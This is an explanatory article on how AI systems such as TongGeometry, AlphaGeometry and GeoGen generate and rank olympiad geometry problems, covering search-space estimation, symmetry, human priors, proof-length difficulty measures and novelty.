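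This produces a set from which no more points can be removed, but it isn't always the smallest set. For example, a figure may contain points U, V and W, where the goal can be proved either with U alone or with V and W together. If the program tests U first, it can remove U because V and W still give a proof. It then can't remove V or W, so it keeps two auxiliary points when one would have been enough.

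Zhu and colleagues also group problems that have the same premises and candidate auxiliaries but different goals. One run of the engine then checks the whole group, which made this stage about five times faster. About 90% of the problems in their training data needed only one auxiliary point, so the incentre example, which needs two, would be among the less common ones.

### Necessary for whom?

Passing both checks means only that this set of rules can't reach the goal without an auxiliary. Wu's algebraic method needs no extra points, and neither do some proofs that a contestant could write by hand.

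The fact in the incentre example can be proved without the points J and K. By the law of sines in triangles AHI and AGI, whose angles at H and G are equal, the line AI splits angle A into two parts whose sines are in the ratio IH : IG. Angle HEI equals B and angle GEI equals C, so the law of sines in triangles EHI and EGI gives IH : IG = sin B : sin C. The median AD also splits angle A into parts whose sines are in this ratio, by the law of sines in triangles ABD and ACD. Only one line through A inside the triangle does this, so I lies on AD. A rule-based program that could compare sines like this might prove the fact from the context alone, and would then reject it as a problem.

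Two systems handle the altitude theorem differently. Trinh and colleagues use it to show what an auxiliary construction is, with D and E as the points a solver must find. Zhu and colleagues give their engine the same theorem as a rule: if AB is perpendicular to CH and AC is perpendicular to BH, then AH is perpendicular to BC. With this rule, the engine gets from the context to the goal in one step.

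Test results show that whether a fact counts as a problem depends on the engine's rules. On the 30 problems of IMO-AG-30, TongGeometry's rules alone solved 18, compared with 7 for a classic deductive database, 15 for AlphaGeometry2's engine and 16 for the GenesisGeo engine. That left 12 problems that needed something beyond TongGeometry's engine, compared with 23 for the classic database. A stronger engine therefore gives a problem generator a stricter test. Some facts that would have counted as problems with the classic database are routine for TongGeometry, and those that still count are at least not provable with a larger set of rules.

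Contestants can use techniques that these engines lack. Chervonyi and colleagues name inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines, as well as projective geometry and the radical axis, the line of points that have equal power with respect to two circles. AlphaGeometry2 has no rules for these techniques and would need longer proofs and more auxiliary constructions without them. A program may therefore propose a problem that seems to require three unlikely new points but that a student who knows inversion can solve in a few lines. The subset test cannot detect this.

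The number of auxiliary points also varies between proofs of the same problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, AlphaGeometry2's developers reported needing more than ten for problem 6 of the 2008 IMO. While developing GenesisGeo, Zhu's group found a proof that uses two, and an IMO gold medallist confirmed that it was correct.

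## How the search is steered through a vast number of constructions

The subset test finds problems in a finished figure, but it doesn't help decide which figure to draw. Most figures contain nothing of interest, and there are far too many to try them all. Zhang and colleagues estimate that TongGeometry could build about 10⁵⁶ mirror-symmetric diagrams in up to 28 actions, which is the number of end points in a tree with 100 choices at each of 28 steps. In its main run, the program reached about 1.85 billion different states in 30 days. At that rate, it would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to reach 10⁵⁶.

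TongGeometry can only sample the vast number of possible constructions, so what it finds depends on how it chooses. Its developers gave it several methods for choosing well. Some stop it from repeating work. Others steer it towards figures like those in past contests, an approach that AlphaGeometry2's developers disagree with.

### Counting a tree from a few of its paths

The developers estimated the size of the space by treating it as a tree, with the blank canvas at the root and a branch for every possible action. They followed 1,024 random paths, multiplied together the numbers of choices available at each step of a path, and averaged the 1,024 products.

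A small tree shows why this works. Suppose there are two possible first actions, one followed by two possible second actions and the other by six, so eight diagrams can result. A random path down the smaller branch gives an estimate of 2 × 2 = 4, and one down the larger branch gives 2 × 6 = 12. Both estimates are wrong, but they are equally likely, and their average is 8, the correct total.

In the toy tree, a random path reaches each diagram on the smaller branch with probability 1/4 and then scores 4, and it reaches each diagram on the larger branch with probability 1/12 and then scores 12. Each diagram therefore adds exactly 1 to the expected score, so the expected score equals the number of diagrams. This is true for a tree of any shape. Knuth (1975), in *Estimating the Efficiency of Backtrack Programs*, published this proof along with the method, which he had worked out in 1962 to predict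 how long an exhaustive search would take.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in most runs if the average depends on rare events. In Knuth's example, an experiment gives 1 with probability 0.999 and 1,000,001 with probability 0.001. The average is 1,001, but someone who ran the experiment 1,024 times would have a 36% chance of never seeing the large number and concluding that the answer is 1. Long products are prone to this problem. A path that offers 20% more choices than usual at each of 28 steps has a product about 165 times the usual one, so a few paths with many choices can account for most of the total. A sample that misses them gives too low an estimate. Knuth warned that his method could give low estimates nearly all the time and, on rare occasions, one that was much too high.

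In *Stochastic Enumeration Method for Counting Trees*, Vaisman and Kroese (2014) constructed a tree on which estimating a count from random paths fails badly. At every step, one branch is a dead end and the other continues, and the only item to count is at the end. With 28 steps, a random path reaches it about once in 268 million tries, so a sample of 1,024 paths would almost certainly give an answer of zero instead of one. They fix this by following several branches at once, level by level. On this tree, following two at a time is enough to get the exact answer.

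The method usually works better on real trees. Knuth tried it on the routes a chess knight can take without crossing its own track. His first ten estimates ranged from 311 to nearly 59 billion and averaged 6.7 billion, while the next ten averaged 0.68 billion. After 1,000 random paths the average had settled at 3.12 billion, and a full count later gave 3.14 billion. None of the 1,000 paths reached a 28th square, although more than seven million routes do.

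Nobody can count every diagram in TongGeometry's tree, so 10⁵⁶ is best read as a rough indication of scale. Even if the estimate were a billion times too high, it would hardly change how a search is planned, because 10⁴⁷ diagrams are also far too many to examine one by one.

### One way to write each construction

A naive search would waste much of its time drawing the same figure in different orders. For example, given a triangle ABC, the program can draw the incentre and the circumcircle (the circle through the three corners) in either order, because neither depends on the other. The resulting figure is the same, but the two orders are separate paths in the tree, and the same point may get a different letter on each. Ten independent actions can be done in 3,628,800 orders.

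A single action can also be written in several ways. In one of the proofs of the 2024 IMO problem, the action IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f) draws Z. Swapping the two lines, or the two letters that name either line, gives the same point, so there are eight ways to write this step.

TongGeometry avoids duplicate construction sequences by using a canonical representation. When sequences differ only in order or naming, three ordering rules allow just one of them. Suppose the accepted order puts the incentre of triangle ABC before its circumcircle. Once the program has drawn the circumcircle, it can no longer add the incentre, because an accepted sequence containing both would have added the incentre first. The program can still reach every figure through the accepted sequence. It can also add steps that depend on the circumcircle, such as marking the point where the median from A meets the circle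 again, because those steps could not have come earlier.

The program can apply rules like these before it draws anything, so it can prune the tree by dropping a branch and everything that would have grown from it. Pruning earlier removes more diagrams. If there are 100 choices at every step, dropping one branch at the fifth action removes 10⁴⁶ possible diagrams with 28 actions.

Knuth shows both kinds of saving on a puzzle called Instant Insanity, in which the player lines up four coloured cubes so that each long side of the row shows all four colours. Each cube has 24 positions, which makes 331,776 arrangements. Many of them are the same arrangement turned round, or differ only on faces that don't matter. Counting each set of duplicates once leaves 18,432 arrangements, 18 times fewer. Placing one cube at a time, and giving up on a row as soon as a colour repeats on a long side, leaves 524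 cases to examine, about 35 times fewer again.

The tree still contains some figures more than once, because TongGeometry's ordering rules don't remove every duplicate. For example, the other proof of the IMO problem draws Z with ExtendEqual(A, I) rather than IntersectLineLine. Since these are different actions, putting the actions in a standard order can't reveal that the two sequences lead to the same figure.

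AlphaGeometry removes repeated theorems after deriving them. Trinh and colleagues gave each parallel worker a different random seed to make repeats less likely, then put the finished theorems into a standard form so that they could compare them. Removing the repeats reduced about 500 million examples to 100 million, but the engine had already spent time deriving the repeats.

### The symmetry map

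Olympiad selectors like symmetrical figures, so TongGeometry tracks symmetry as it draws. It uses a symmetry map, a table that pairs each point with its counterpart.

One result the program found shows what the table contains. In triangle ABC, let D, E and F be the feet of the altitudes from A, B and C, and let H be the point where the altitudes meet. Let Q be the centre of the circle through B, C and H, and N the centre of the circle through D, E and F. Then N is the midpoint of AQ. Swapping B with C and E with F leaves this description unchanged. The map therefore pairs B with C, E with F, and each of the other points with itself.

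The program finds the mirror image of an action by replacing each point with its partner. If B and C are partners, for example, the foot of the perpendicular from B to CA becomes the foot of the perpendicular from C to AB. In a symmetrical diagram, choosing one action of each pair therefore determines the other.

The result about N has a short proof. Let O be the centre of the circle through A, B and C. Q is the reflection of O in the line BC, and the segments AH and OQ are parallel and equal in length. AHQO is therefore a parallelogram, so its diagonals AQ and HO have the same midpoint. N is the midpoint of HO by a classical theorem, so it is also the midpoint of AQ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a known lemma, and point out that the same construction works at B and C, which makes N the midpoint of three segments and turns the mirror symmetry into a rotational one.

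A figure can also have too much symmetry. For example, if a program repeats every construction at all three corners, the figure grows by three points at a time and most of its facts repeat each other. TongGeometry stops work on a diagram early when it becomes over-symmetric, which leaves more time for other diagrams.

### The prior from 196 past problems

Many symmetrical diagrams are dull. To make interesting ones more likely, TongGeometry picks each action at random but weights the choice by a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each action is to be a good one. The prior comes from statistics on 196 past olympiad problems, so steps that are common in contest figures come up more often. AlphaGeometry, by contrast, gives every eligible construction the same chance.

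A mild preference at each step compounds over a long construction. If the weights make each of the ten steps in a contest-like figure twice as likely as an even draw would, the program is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to draw that figure. If the weights instead halve the chance of each step in an unfamiliar ten-step figure, the program is only 1/1,024 as likely to draw it.

The weights also come from a small sample of 196 problems. That is enough to show that midpoints are common and that contest figures often include an incentre. But the statistics are a poor guide to whether a construction that appears in only one or two of the problems, or in none, deserves more attention.

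### Restarting from promising diagrams

Even with good weights, a random search will rarely find the same fruitful diagram twice. If each step had 100 equally likely choices, the chance of repeating a particular sequence of ten actions would be one in 10²⁰. TongGeometry therefore saves promising unfinished diagrams in a replay buffer and sometimes restarts from one of them.

Each saved diagram has a score of 8, 4, 2 or 1 and counts in proportion to it. An overlap filter keeps the buffer from filling with near-copies. Without it, variants of a single rich figure could crowd out everything else, since adding almost any harmless point to a rich figure gives another one.

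One diagram in the buffer, a favourite of olympiad coaches, contains a mixtilinear incircle, which touches two sides of a triangle and touches the triangle's circumcircle from the inside. This definition sets three conditions at once and doesn't show how to draw the circle, but the stored diagram constructs it in ordinary steps. The construction starts with a triangle ABC, its incentre D, the centre E of the circle through A, C and D, and the centre F of the circle through A, B and D.

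E and F are the midpoints of the arcs AC and AB of the circumcircle. The proof for E starts by extending BD until it meets the circumcircle again at M. Since BD bisects angle B, M is the midpoint of arc AC, so MA equals MC. Angles MCD and MDC are both equal to half of angle B plus half of angle C, so MC equals MD. M is therefore the same distance from A, C and D, so it is the centre E.

The next step is to draw the line through D perpendicular to AD. It meets AB at G and AC at H, the points where the mixtilinear incircle touches the two sides, a fact that MathWorld credits to Veldkamp. Finally, the lines FG and EH meet at T, the point where the mixtilinear incircle touches the circumcircle. This is because an enlargement centred on T takes the mixtilinear incircle to the circumcircle. It takes AB, which touches the smaller circle at G, to a parallel line that touches the circumcircle at F,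 the midpoint of arc AB. So T, G and F lie on one line, and the same argument for AC shows that T, H and E do too. Swapping B and C exchanges E with F and G with H, and leaves A, D and T in place.

In *the mixtilinear incircle*, Chen (2015) describes asking a summer class to find as many coincidences as they could in a picture of this circle, to show them how much one figure can contain. Students without much olympiad experience couldn't see when four points lay on a common circle. Chen had learned to do this through long practice and found it useful for both setting and solving problems. A program with a deductive database doesn't need this skill, because it derives the circles from its rules. Drawing the mixtilinear incircles at all three corners gives more to find. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Mixtilinear Incircles* illustrates a theorem that the three lines joining each corner to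 the point where its mixtilinear incircle touches the circumcircle meet at one point.

Experienced problem setters know figures like this by heart and build on them, and the buffer lets the program do much the same. Zhang and colleagues describe the stored states as scaffolds for more complicated problems. Reusing these states reduces variety, because many of the resulting problems will build on the same few figures. The overlap filter can limit this repetition but not eliminate it.

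### What 30 days of searching produced

For the main run, Zhang and colleagues used 10,368 processor cores for 30 days.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Paths followed | 170,883,417 |
| Unique paths | 143,379,886 |
| Configurations with auxiliaries | 109,157,477 |
| Unique configurations | 70,703,508 |
| Problems after filtering | 6,688,310,403 |
| Symmetric problems | 4,096,680,574 |

About 16% of the paths repeated one the program had already followed. Ordering rules can't prevent this, because two cores that choose at random will sometimes make the same choices. The unique paths passed through 1.85 billion unique states, or about 13 for each path, and yielded roughly three configurations for every four paths. About a third of these configurations were repeats, as expected when different paths share much of the same figure.

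The numbers shrink at each stage up to this point. They then grow from 70.7 million configurations to 6.69 billion problems, because one configuration can have many goals, about 95 on average.

The reported number of problems therefore depends heavily on what counts as a problem. Zhang and colleagues count every combination of context, goal and auxiliaries. The 95 problems from an average configuration share the same given figure and hidden points, and differ only in what the solver must prove. A contest could hardly use two of them, since a student who had solved one would already know what to add to the figure for the other. Some of the goals may also be closely related, such as proving that A, I and D are collinear in the incentre example and proving the equal angles that follow from this.

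For finding contest problems, 70.7 million is the more useful number. It is still an overcount, because two configurations can count as different when one merely has an extra point. The goals may also be unevenly distributed, since an average of 95 per configuration could mean that most have about that many, or that a few have very many and most have only one or two.

### How AlphaGeometry's random diagrams compare

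AlphaGeometry's generator had almost the same amount of processor time as TongGeometry's. Trinh and colleagues ran it on 100,000 parallel workers for 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours, and TongGeometry's run took 7.5 million core-hours. If each worker had one core of similar speed, Zhang and colleagues are fair to claim that they stayed within the same computational budget.

AlphaGeometry's generator builds its random figures one object at a time, which avoids contradictory conditions. It can also use steps that involve a random number, such as placing a point so that an angle has a given size. Trinh and colleagues used it to sample nearly a billion sets of premises. About 9 million of the resulting 100 million unique theorems needed an auxiliary construction.

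TongGeometry's 6.69 billion is more than 700 times AlphaGeometry's 9 million. AlphaGeometry's generator needed about 48 minutes of processor time for each theorem with an auxiliary construction, while TongGeometry needed four seconds. Much of that gap comes from counting every goal separately. AlphaGeometry's 9 million theorems can't have come from more than 9 million configurations, so TongGeometry found at least 7.9 times as many configurations. This is still a large advantage for the same budget, but these totals don't separate the effect of steering the search from that of a better engine.

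For AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues still used random diagrams, but a much faster engine let them use figures twice as large. The theorems had up to twice as many points and premises, and the proofs had up to ten times as many steps. They expanded the training set to around 300 million theorems and rebalanced it so that about half the proofs included auxiliary points, up from 9%. That makes roughly 150 million theorems with auxiliary points, all from figures drawn without reference to past contests.

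AlphaGeometry2 also broadened the kinds of theorem that a random diagram can yield. For every point, its generator records which points control that point's movement. If A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, then D moves only when B or C does. If A can instead be anywhere on the line BC, then A also counts among the points that control its own position. Suppose the engine proves that a point W always lies on the circle through U, V and S, and that W depends on some point that the other three don't depend on. Moving that point moves W but not the circle, so the generator has found a locus theorem stating that W moves along a fixed circle. Seventeen patterns of this sort give the 11 types of locus statement in AlphaGeometry2's language.

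### Whether to learn from human taste

A search that treats all constructions alike produces very little that resembles a contest problem, which is the case for using a human prior. Trinh and colleagues found none of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 among AlphaGeometry's 100 million theorems, though they did find nearly 20 from an older collection made up mostly of well-known theorems and moderately difficult problems. Only about 0.05% of the proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the IMO problems, which leaves about 50,000 candidates if longer proofs indicate harder problems. Most of the figures also lacked symmetry.

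Chervonyi and colleagues name TongGeometry as an example of the approach they chose to avoid. They start only from random diagrams, for two reasons. One is contamination, since success on past problems is weaker evidence of ability if those problems shaped the training data. The other is that random diagrams may lead to kinds of theorem people don't already know.

The worry about contamination has some basis for TongGeometry, because its developers drew one of their test sets from the same pool of past problems that supplied the search statistics. They report that none of the test problems appear in the training data, and a table of common construction steps contains far less information than a problem and its solution would. Still, the statistics gave the program some information about the style of the test, which a generator that begins with random diagrams would not have.

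The best example Chervonyi and colleagues offer for the second reason comes from solving problems. In problem 3 of the 2013 IMO, A₁, B₁ and C₁ are the points where the three excircles of triangle ABC touch its sides. (An excircle lies outside the triangle and touches one side and the extensions of the other two.) The centre of the circle through these three points lies on the circumcircle of ABC, and contestants have to prove that the triangle has a right angle. AlphaGeometry2 added a single point, the midpoint D of the arc from A to C that contains B. This let it show that B, A₁, D and the centre of the excircle opposite A lie on one circle, which happens only if AB is perpendicular to AC. Chervonyi and colleagues call the choice of D highly unconventional because it breaks the symmetry of the figure. A program that had learned to prefer symmetric figures might rarely try it.

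Zhang and colleagues concede that a prior taken from past olympiads helps the program find contest-like problems quickly but may lead it to miss forms of problem that people haven't yet learned to value. How much it misses is hard to judge. The search wasn't limited to symmetrical figures, since about 2.6 billion of the problems, or 39%, aren't symmetrical. But all of them came from the same run, with the same weights on the choice of actions.

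Random diagrams also reflect human taste. AlphaGeometry's list of constructions includes ready-made steps for points that generations of geometers thought worth naming, such as the centroid or an excentre of a triangle. Trinh and colleagues credit these steps for the well-known theorems that their generator rediscovered. A generator that could only place points and draw lines and circles would be more neutral, but it would take far longer to find anything a geometer would recognise.

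The results so far don't show that a human prior is necessary for training a solver. AlphaGeometry2 learned from random diagrams and solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, as TongGeometry did. The case for a prior is stronger when proposing problems, because a figure that selectors and contestants find unattractive won't get into a contest, however original it is. But the people who judged TongGeometry's proposals had learned their taste from the same tradition as the 196 problems, so their approval can't show what the search left out.

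## How problems are ranked for difficulty and quality

Reading nonstop at one minute per problem, a person would need about 12,700 years to read TongGeometry's 6.69 billion problems, and 134 years to read just one from each of the 70.7 million configurations. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that nobody had an automatic way to pick out the few that would suit an olympiad. They therefore drew up a rubric of criteria that a program can compute, and recruited two strong contestants to read a batch of candidates.

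### What the rubric measures

The main measure of difficulty is proof trace length. A recorded proof is a graph that links each fact to the facts it follows from, and the trace length is the number of links. In the ExtendEqual proof of the 2024 IMO problem, for example, the first line follows from three facts, so it adds three links, and the last line follows from two earlier lines, so it adds two. The printed proof has 64 links, but it takes many facts about the figure as known, so a trace back to the seed facts would be longer.

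Zhang and colleagues chart the relationship between trace length and problem difficulty in the preprint. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* reports separate evidence that length and difficulty are connected: AlphaGeometry generally needed longer proofs for the problems on which IMO contestants did badly.

The rubric also includes the number of context actions, the steps needed to draw what the contestant is given. Fewer is better, because selectors want a short statement. But the number is only a rough guide to the statement's length, because it depends on which constructions the system treats as single steps. For example, an incentre is one action, although a student with a ruler and compass needs several steps to draw it. The system needs several actions to draw a mixtilinear incircle, which a coach can name in two words.

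Another criterion is the number of new facts per auxiliary action, which measures how much each hidden addition achieves. In the ExtendEqual proof, 33 lines of deduction follow from one added point. A proof of the same length with eleven added points would average only three lines per point, and a contestant would have to find all eleven. A high ratio comes close to what Soifer wants from a problem, which is a solution that is hard to discover but easy to see once shown. Ranking by this ratio alone would probably favour cluttered figures, because a new point in a crowded figure has more lines and circles to interact with. Counting context actions helps to correct for this.

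The last criterion is symmetry, and the rubric prefers self-symmetry to mirror and rotational symmetry. A goal is presumably self-symmetric if replacing every point with its partner in the symmetry map gives the same goal again. In the incentre example, swapping B and C leaves the goal "A, I and D are collinear" unchanged, but it turns "angle BAI equals angle BAD" into a different goal, "angle CAI equals angle CAD". The collinearity makes the better problem because it doesn't arbitrarily single out one side of the triangle. Rotational symmetry usually makes the statement longer, because the figure repeats a construction at all three corners.

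The preprint gives no weights or formula for combining these criteria into one score, so even someone who had all 6.69 billion problems couldn't reproduce the developers' choices. For example, if one problem has a trace of 900 and 14 context actions, and another has a trace of 450 and six context actions, the first is probably harder and the second is tidier, but the criteria alone don't determine which one to send to a contest.

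### GeoGen

The idea for the rubric came from GeoGen, which Patrik Bak wrote for a master's thesis in 2020. Zhang and colleagues thank Bak for detailed discussions about designing the rubric and generating good proposals.

GeoGen starts with a simple figure, such as a triangle, and keeps adding points, lines and circles. It tests possible statements on random versions of the figure, and in practice five versions are enough to expose a false one. GeoGen then tries to prove the remaining statements and discards the ones it can prove, because Bak wanted the hardest problems and a theorem that a simple prover can prove quickly isn't hard enough. Its prover only has to clear away the easy theorems quickly, while most theorem provers are built to prove as much as possible, however long it takes. GeoGen ranks the unproved statements on four aspects, which Bak chose from years of experience writing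 geometry problems.

TongGeometry uses failure in much the same way as GeoGen, by looking for facts that its rules can't derive from the context alone. But it also has a proof, with auxiliary points, of each theorem it keeps, and can measure the proof's length. GeoGen has no proofs of its theorems, so it can't distinguish a theorem that needs one clever step from one that needs forty.

GeoGen's problems had reached serious contests years before TongGeometry's. Two were on the shortlist for the 2020 IMO. One, G6, appeared exactly as the program had generated it. The other, G3, was generalised after someone solved the generated version, in which a point D was the reflection of B in the midpoint of AC, making ABCD a parallelogram. Other GeoGen problems appeared in the Iranian Geometry Olympiad, the Middle European Mathematical Olympiad and the Czech-Polish-Slovak match, and the program helped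 to create problem 4 of the 2022 IMO.

This history contradicts some of the publicity for TongGeometry. *我国在通用人工智能逻辑推理领域实现重大跨越* (Yang, 2026), a news report for China's Science and Technology Daily, described TongGeometry's three successful proposals as the first original AI problems to enter a high-level human contest. GeoGen's lack of a neural network doesn't justify calling TongGeometry's problems the first by an AI, because TongGeometry's search for problems didn't rely on one either. Its developers trained the system's language models afterwards, on the problems that the search had found.

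### The human readers

Before the deadlines of the two 2024 contests they entered, Zhang and colleagues asked Xingjian Liang, a 2023 IMO gold medalist, and Jingyu Xie, a student member of the Chinese national team, to examine a batch of problems by hand. The search was still in its initial phase, so the full 6.69 billion problems weren't yet available, and the finished collection may contain better problems than the ten the developers submitted.

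The preprint omits how many problems Liang and Xie read, how many they rejected and why, and whether they agreed with each other. The numbers matter for judging the rubric. If they read 20 problems and kept ten, the rubric had already done most of the selecting, but if they read 20,000, it had only shortened the list, and the final selection depended on their taste. Their reasons for rejecting problems would also have been useful, because those problems had presumably scored well on the rubric's criteria.

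A language model could rate far more problems than two students could, but its ratings might not help much in finding interesting ones. Mishra and colleagues asked 12 language models to rate the same contest problems as their online participants. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings of interest and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models matched people's ratings about as well as another group of people would. However, the reasoning models rated interest and difficulty almost identically, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 within one person's ratings. A reasoning model asked for interesting problems might therefore mostly return hard ones, which trace length already identifies with less computation. The study used only 18 problems and models from 2025, and newer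 models may separate interest from difficulty better.

### Does a hard proof make a beautiful problem?

China Daily quoted Chi Zhang as saying that a proposition has "aesthetic value" as an olympiad problem when its proof is far more difficult than its construction is complex. In the Chinese quotation that Yang gives, the difficulty must be "markedly" (显著) higher. Neither version includes a threshold, but two of the rubric's criteria make the idea measurable. By those criteria, a problem with aesthetic value would have a long trace and few context actions.

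The comparison has an advantage over looking for complicated figures because, as Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2024) point out in *Showing Proofs, Assessing Difficulty with GeoGebra Discovery*, anyone can draw an elaborate figure and then state something obvious about it. In their example, a program tested some 700 statements about a triangle with its midpoints and medians and found 42 true ones in two seconds. These included the statements that the medians meet at a point and that the midpoint of AB lies on AB. Both come from the same small figure, and Zhang's condition correctly ranks the first higher.

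The trouble starts when someone has to put a number on the difficulty of a proof. Consider the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet. Let P be the point where the altitudes from A and B cross. Written with dot products, which are zero for perpendicular directions, the two given conditions are

(P − A) · (C − B) = 0

(P − B) · (C − A) = 0.

Subtracting the first from the second and simplifying gives

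(P − C) · (B − A) = 0,

which means that P is also on the altitude from C.

Kovács, Recio and Vélez measure difficulty by writing the conclusion as a sum of the given equations, each multiplied by some polynomial, and taking the highest degree among the multipliers. Here the multipliers are 1 and −1, so the theorem scores 0. If the program instead describes each altitude by an extra point on it, as GeoGebra Discovery does when a user draws the figure, the score is 1. If it then fixes A at (0, 0) and B at (0, 1), a routine step to reduce the number of variables, the score becomes 2, even though the theorem is the same. The measure is still informative, since it rated the olympiad problems they tried as much harder than school problems, but small differences in the score may only reflect how someone wrote the problem down.

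Rule-based proofs have the same weakness. The altitude theorem is a single rule in GenesisGeo but needs two auxiliary points in AlphaGeometry, so by Zhang's standard it would have aesthetic value when proved in AlphaGeometry but almost none when proved in GenesisGeo.

Using one engine doesn't entirely solve this. TongGeometry's two proofs of the 2024 IMO problem use the same extra point and the same rules, but the ExtendEqual proof has 64 printed links and the IntersectLineLine proof has 89, or 39% more. Since the program stores only the first proof it finds, a problem's measured difficulty depends partly on how the program drew the figure. Differences of this size hardly matter when comparing a trace of 100 with one of 1,000, but they make it pointless to rank a problem with a trace of 300 against one with a trace of 350.

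There is some evidence that the length of rule-based proofs tracks how hard people find the problems. In *Comparing human perception, computer-algebra, and generative AI approaches for ranking elementary geometry*, Kovács, Recio and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on school theorems. They took the size of the proof graph from Java Geometry Expert, which uses a deductive database as TongGeometry does, and asked 11 mathematics students aged 18 in Szeged, Hungary, how hard the theorems were.

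| Theorem | Algebraic score | Proof graph size | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales' theorem | 4 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Intercept theorem | 7 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Tangent-secant theorem | 6 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Wallace-Simson theorem | 16 | 53 | 4.8 |
| Nine-point circle | 18 | 94 | 5.0 |
| Euler's line | 7 | 120 | 5.4 |

The algebraic score rates Euler's line (the line through three of a triangle's centres) the same as the intercept theorem, a basic fact about parallel lines. By proof graph size, Euler's line is the most complicated theorem in the table, and the students agreed. Across the seven theorems with both figures (the six above and the converse of Thales' theorem), the correlation between graph size and students' ratings is 0.84. This is encouraging for TongGeometry's measure, but the sample is tiny and three large proofs account for much of the correlation. The match is poor among the easy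 theorems. The intercept theorem has the smallest graph, but the students found it harder than Thales' theorem.

Proof length is a worse measure when the prover can pad its answer. The correlation between the length of ChatGPT's proofs and human ratings was initially −0.07, but rose to 0.50 after the researchers gave ChatGPT more precise theorem statements.

Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not measure beauty. A problem with a two-line statement and a three-page trigonometric solution would easily satisfy Zhang's condition, but Soifer would reject it because of that solution. Disguising a known result can also make a proof longer without improving the problem. Evan Chen, blogging as vEnhance, described making new problems by first manipulating a known result into an equivalent one. This gives a legitimate problem that "you could take" to an olympiad, but Chen considered it probably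 "somewhat contrived and uninteresting" and used it only as a starting point. Chen then added lines, circles and points until a new conjecture appeared, and got a new problem this way on all four attempts.

The opposite error is to undervalue a short proof. A well-known proof that the three altitudes of a triangle ABC meet at a point starts by drawing a line through each corner parallel to the opposite side. These lines form a larger triangle, and A, B and C are the midpoints of its sides. Each altitude of ABC is therefore the perpendicular bisector of one of the larger triangle's sides, and those three bisectors meet at the centre of the larger triangle's circumcircle. The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in thinking of the larger triangle. A program that counts links ignores how rare an idea is, so it would rate a problem like this as easy.

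People also differ in how much they care about difficulty. The squared correlation that Mishra and colleagues found averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across participants. For some participants, the interesting problems were mostly the hard ones, while for others difficulty had little to do with interest.

Zhang's condition therefore works better as a filter than as a definition. A problem that is no harder to prove than to draw is unlikely to interest an olympiad jury, so the condition removes many poor problems. To test whether it can also find the best of the remaining problems, the developers could have mixed high-scoring problems with random ones from the same search, hidden the scores, and asked experienced problem setters to rate them all on a scale like the one Chen uses for USEMO. The preprint contains no such test. The statement to China Daily that TongGeometry can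 "precisely capture" problems that meet mathematicians' aesthetic standards goes well beyond the published evidence.

### Other ideas of what makes a theorem interesting

Researchers were trying to get computers to recognise interesting mathematics long before TongGeometry. In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh surveyed five programs that invented concepts and made conjectures, and identified six things that can make a conjecture interesting: examples support it, it is new, it is surprising, it applies to many cases, it has the right complexity, or it helps with a task the user has set.

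Zhang's condition improves on a single measure of complexity by treating the statement and the proof differently, but it doesn't cover surprise. Chen kept working on the figure with the incircle because a point seemed to lie on a line for no visible reason. Chen was surprised before having a proof, so the length of the proof can't have caused the surprise. A program might estimate surprise by counting how many previously unconnected parts of the figure a fact connects, but the rubric's nearest criterion, new facts per auxiliary action, measures how productive the hidden points are.

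The surveyed programs also show how easily human taste can influence a score that seems automatic. AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that explored sets and whole numbers, had 43 rules for judging whether a concept was interesting. Colton and colleagues found that 33 of them based a concept's interest on that of something else, for example by treating a concept as interesting if it was closely related to another interesting concept. So when a user showed interest in a concept by naming it, AM tended to build its theory around that concept. TongGeometry has no user to steer it this way, but statistics from 196 past problems introduce human preferences before the search starts.

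*Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti, 2024) lists eight filters from earlier work. One of them, "obviousness", is the number of inferences in a derivation and is close to trace length. Others count the symbols in a statement or the different kinds of symbol, much as TongGeometry counts context actions. Two more are surprise and usefulness, meaning how much a theorem has contributed to proofs of further interesting theorems. Quaresma et al. call these filters speculative because nobody has validated them, and propose surveying experts to find out which properties matter.

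They also offer a proof that the problem is undecidable. It uses Rice's theorem, a general result about computer programs, to show that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary theorem-generating program produces interesting theorems. They conclude that a deterministic program can't find interesting problems and that heuristics are the best anyone can hope for. The undecidability result is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. By the same theorem, no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print "2 + 2 = 4", yet it is easy to write a program that prints it. TongGeometry only has to rank a finite list of problems, and it could compute any of the filters above for every one of them. The obstacle is that nobody knows which filter matches the opinions of good judges, so the proposed surveys are more useful than the theorem.

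A program can also learn the criteria instead of having people choose them by hand. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025) built an environment called Fermat in which a program can form concepts and prove theorems, and used evolutionary algorithms to search for functions that score how interesting a mathematical object is. To learn to judge olympiad problems in a similar way, a program would need examples of problems that good judges reject as well as ones they accept, and the problems that Liang and Xie rejected would have been a start.

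### Novelty and the nine-point centre

A problem can be hard, tidy and symmetrical and still be useless for a contest because people already know it. Colton and colleagues distinguish several ways a conjecture can fail to be new to a program. The program may have made it before, perhaps in an equivalent form, or it may be an obvious corollary of an earlier conjecture. TongGeometry's ordering rules and removal of duplicates eliminate many repeats, though some close variants remain. All of this concerns only the system's own output, so it can't show whether a problem has already appeared in a contest.

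The lemma about the nine-point centre shows the gap. It is the symmetrical result described earlier, in which the centre of the circle through the feet of a triangle's altitudes is the midpoint of AQ. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues call it a lemma "known in the community" and cite an 1892 history of the nine-point circle and Chen's olympiad textbook. With the points relabelled, it is also the first of the four problems they proposed to the Beijing contest, which picked a different one.

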